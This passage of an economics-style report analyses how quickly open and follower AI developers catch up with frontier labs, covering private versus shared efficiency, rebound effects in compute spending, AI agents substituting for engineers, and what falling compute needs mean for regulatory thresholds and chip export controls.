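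Other comparisons give similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on its own measure of these skills in October 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

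The lag is surprisingly short given how little compute some followers use. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Efficiency gains of 3× to 10× a year would explain only a 1.7- to 3-fold reduction over that period. Some of the rest could come from distillation, training aimed at benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 compute estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

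Followers therefore don't depend only on what they can train themselves. Users of open models can skip training, but they still have to pay for the chips that run the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3, a later model that reached the frontier, had no clear economic advantage over its closed rivals once users accounted for its speed and the number of tokens it needed. Other open models, however, match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices.

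### Whether the gap closes

Some researchers expect developers with fixed budgets to catch up with the leader eventually. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Under the paper's scaling law, the difference in loss between their models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because both models approach the lowest possible loss.

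A small difference in loss may still matter a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark. On most measures without a limit, it closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A capability scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, such as the Epoch index, grows too fast for the gap to close. By the calibration in the earlier section on feedback, a leader with ten times the training compute and equally good algorithms would stay 15 points ahead indefinitely.

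A small difference in accuracy per step can become a large difference in success on long tasks. Suppose one agent gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9%. On a task of 100 steps that allows no mistakes, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. A customer who wants to hand over the whole task therefore has a strong reason to pay for the better agent, but a customer who checks every step has little reason to. Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can be worth a lot in direct competition, such as automated trading.

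### Shared and private efficiency

Suppose a leader has secret methods that make its training k times as efficient as anyone else's. An entrant must then spend k times as much to match it. With k at 3, the $167 million model in the table would cost the entrant $500 million. If public methods improve by a factor of g each year, the entrant could instead wait until they catch up:

**delay in years = ln k / ln g**

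A developer whose secret methods are three times as efficient as public ones would be a year ahead if public methods improve 3× a year, and a little under six months ahead if they improve 10× a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate developers' private efficiency from shared progress. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with each model's training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently.

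These factors reflect better data and help from teacher models as well as secret methods. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. At the frontier, the developer mattered much less. Training compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, and the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold over that time. Private efficiency mainly helped companies make small models cheaply. The data end before agents did much research, so automation could since have changed the balance between compute and private efficiency.

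Leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect methods to spread mainly through staff who change employers, leaks and independent discovery. Methods also spread through open code. Muon, for example, came from a public contest and was later used in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. If agents make more of the discoveries, fewer employees may know the details, so less could spread when staff change employers.

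Agents could also help followers rediscover secret methods. In Prime Intellect's offline speedrun experiment, for example, Kimi K3 closed about half of the gap to the best result claimed by humans in roughly 700 chip-hours. But some of the methods may already have been in its training data, and testing a recipe for a tiny model takes much less compute than testing one for a frontier model.

A shortage of chips would make rediscovery harder. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute. Under their equation, if a 1% rise in experiment compute eventually adds 1% to algorithmic efficiency, a follower with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute ends up with a tenth of its efficiency and needs ten times its training compute to match the leader's capability. This is a pessimistic case for followers because it leaves out what they can copy and the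 value of knowing that something works.

Automated research would widen the gap if leaders kept enough of the gains secret. Suppose a leader's efficiency improves 5× a year while public methods improve 3×. After three years, a follower would have to spend 4.6 times as much as the leader for the same capability (k = 4.6). Repeating the original $500 million model would cost the leader $4 million and a follower $19 million, which many companies could still afford. At the frontier, the $6.9 billion run in the table would cost an entrant $32 billion.

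### Savings and larger runs

Developers can keep the savings from an efficiency gain or spend them on more compute. Economists call the extra use that follows such a gain the rebound effect. Suppose a 1% fall in the price of effective compute raises the amount developers buy by ε%. If efficiency improves by a factor of g, their total spending is multiplied by g^(ε−1).

| Response to price, ε | Effective compute bought after a 3× gain | Total spending |
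|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.58× |
| 1 | 3× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |

So far, spending has risen. DeepSeek's R1, a cheap reasoning model released in January 2025, led many investors to expect that AI would need fewer chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that demand for compute did not fall afterwards, and that use of both open and closed models grew.

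Each year, the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold and algorithms became roughly three times as efficient, so effective compute rose about 7-fold even without cheaper chips. If lower prices had caused all of the growth in effective compute, the price elasticity of demand, ε, would be about 1.8. The true value is probably lower, because competition and investors' optimism would have raised spending anyway. Individual runs can shrink even when the total grows, as happened with GPT-5.

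Total spending could fall if customers stopped paying more for better models, if followers caught up before a leader had recovered the cost of its model, or if investors ran out of money or patience. In the memory-scarcity scenario, leaders recover their costs only from the minority of customers who need the best model, while open models serve everyone else.

If a shortage of capital slowed the growth of compute, developers might need every efficiency gain just to maintain the pace of progress, leaving them no savings to keep. According to Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 because of this slowdown. The forecast assumes that AI labour can't make up for missing compute, so it would be too pessimistic if automated research worked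 well with few chips.

Cheaper models may also move profits to other companies without reducing total spending. When free open-source software spread from the early 1990s, companies that controlled distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships generally found ways to make money from it. Cloud companies are in a similar position because they can rent out chips whichever model customers choose.

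### From engineers to compute

Expert engineers have been one of the scarcest inputs to AI research, and a new developer can't quickly hire a team with years of experience. It can now buy compute to run AI agents that do some of that team's work.

In a hypothetical example, AI research agents help a wealthy newcomer with many chips more than a university with few. The university has 1 unit of chips and 1 unit of skilled staff, while the newcomer has 10 units of chips and 0.1 units of staff. If research output is the square root of the product of chips and labour, both produce 1 unit. Each then uses a tenth of its chips to run agents, and every 0.1 units of chips used this way supplies as much labour as 1 unit of staff. The university's output rises to about 1.3, and the newcomer's to about 9.5.

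Under these assumptions, agents mostly help entrants that have money and chips but few experts, such as cloud companies, wealthy states and chip makers with poor software. The university still benefits, especially on work that needs little testing, such as writing kernels. A small company with neglected code could save a larger share of its costs than a frontier developer, but would still be far behind.

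The example exaggerates the newcomer's gain by treating an agent's work as equal to an expert's. People still choose the research problems, and someone has to keep a large cluster running. The newcomer may also have to use weaker agents, since leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

### Compute thresholds and chip export controls

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, because regulators can measure compute before anyone has tested the model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶.

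A fixed threshold covers more models as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Most of these would be well behind the frontier by then. Better algorithms also make the models just below the threshold more capable. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and had a capability score of 126, while the newer Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold.

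DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimate would put the model on the other side. The AI Security Institute placed its hacking skills between those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can also improve a model without much more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, longer reasoning when the model is used, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute.

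Regulators can change a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an initial filter and discusses how to update it, as well as alternatives such as effective compute and direct tests of capability. Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose. A regulator that wants to cover only frontier models has to raise it as the leaders' training runs grow, while one that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous skill has to lower it each year as training that skill takes less compute.

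Lowering the threshold works only while regulators can find the training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors. Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days at 40% utilisation takes about 29,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after three years. If it falls 10× a year, 29 would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

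Chip export controls face the same problem. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much compute Chinese developers can use. If controls cut a developer's training compute to a tenth, it would reach a given capability about two years later if compute efficiency improves 3× a year, or one year later at 10×. Chinese developers actually lag by seven months, perhaps because they can distil American models and copy published methods. This lag doesn't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. Agents that write kernels could weaken the controls further by making Chinese chips easier to use.

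Pilz and colleagues point out that using a model on a large scale takes many chips even after training becomes cheap. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. With 32 billion active weights and 10% utilisation, one chip could run about 30 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A million such agents would need about 32,000 chips, more than the 100-day training run above uses. Limits on chips can therefore restrict how many agents a country or company runs and how many experiments it can do.

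This protection is weaker against harm that takes only a few copies of a model, such as a single cyberattack. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest testing the leaders' models early and using the time before others catch up to prepare defences. Based on the lags in hacking measured in 2026, defenders would have four to seven months from a closed model's release, plus any time the developer had spent testing it privately.
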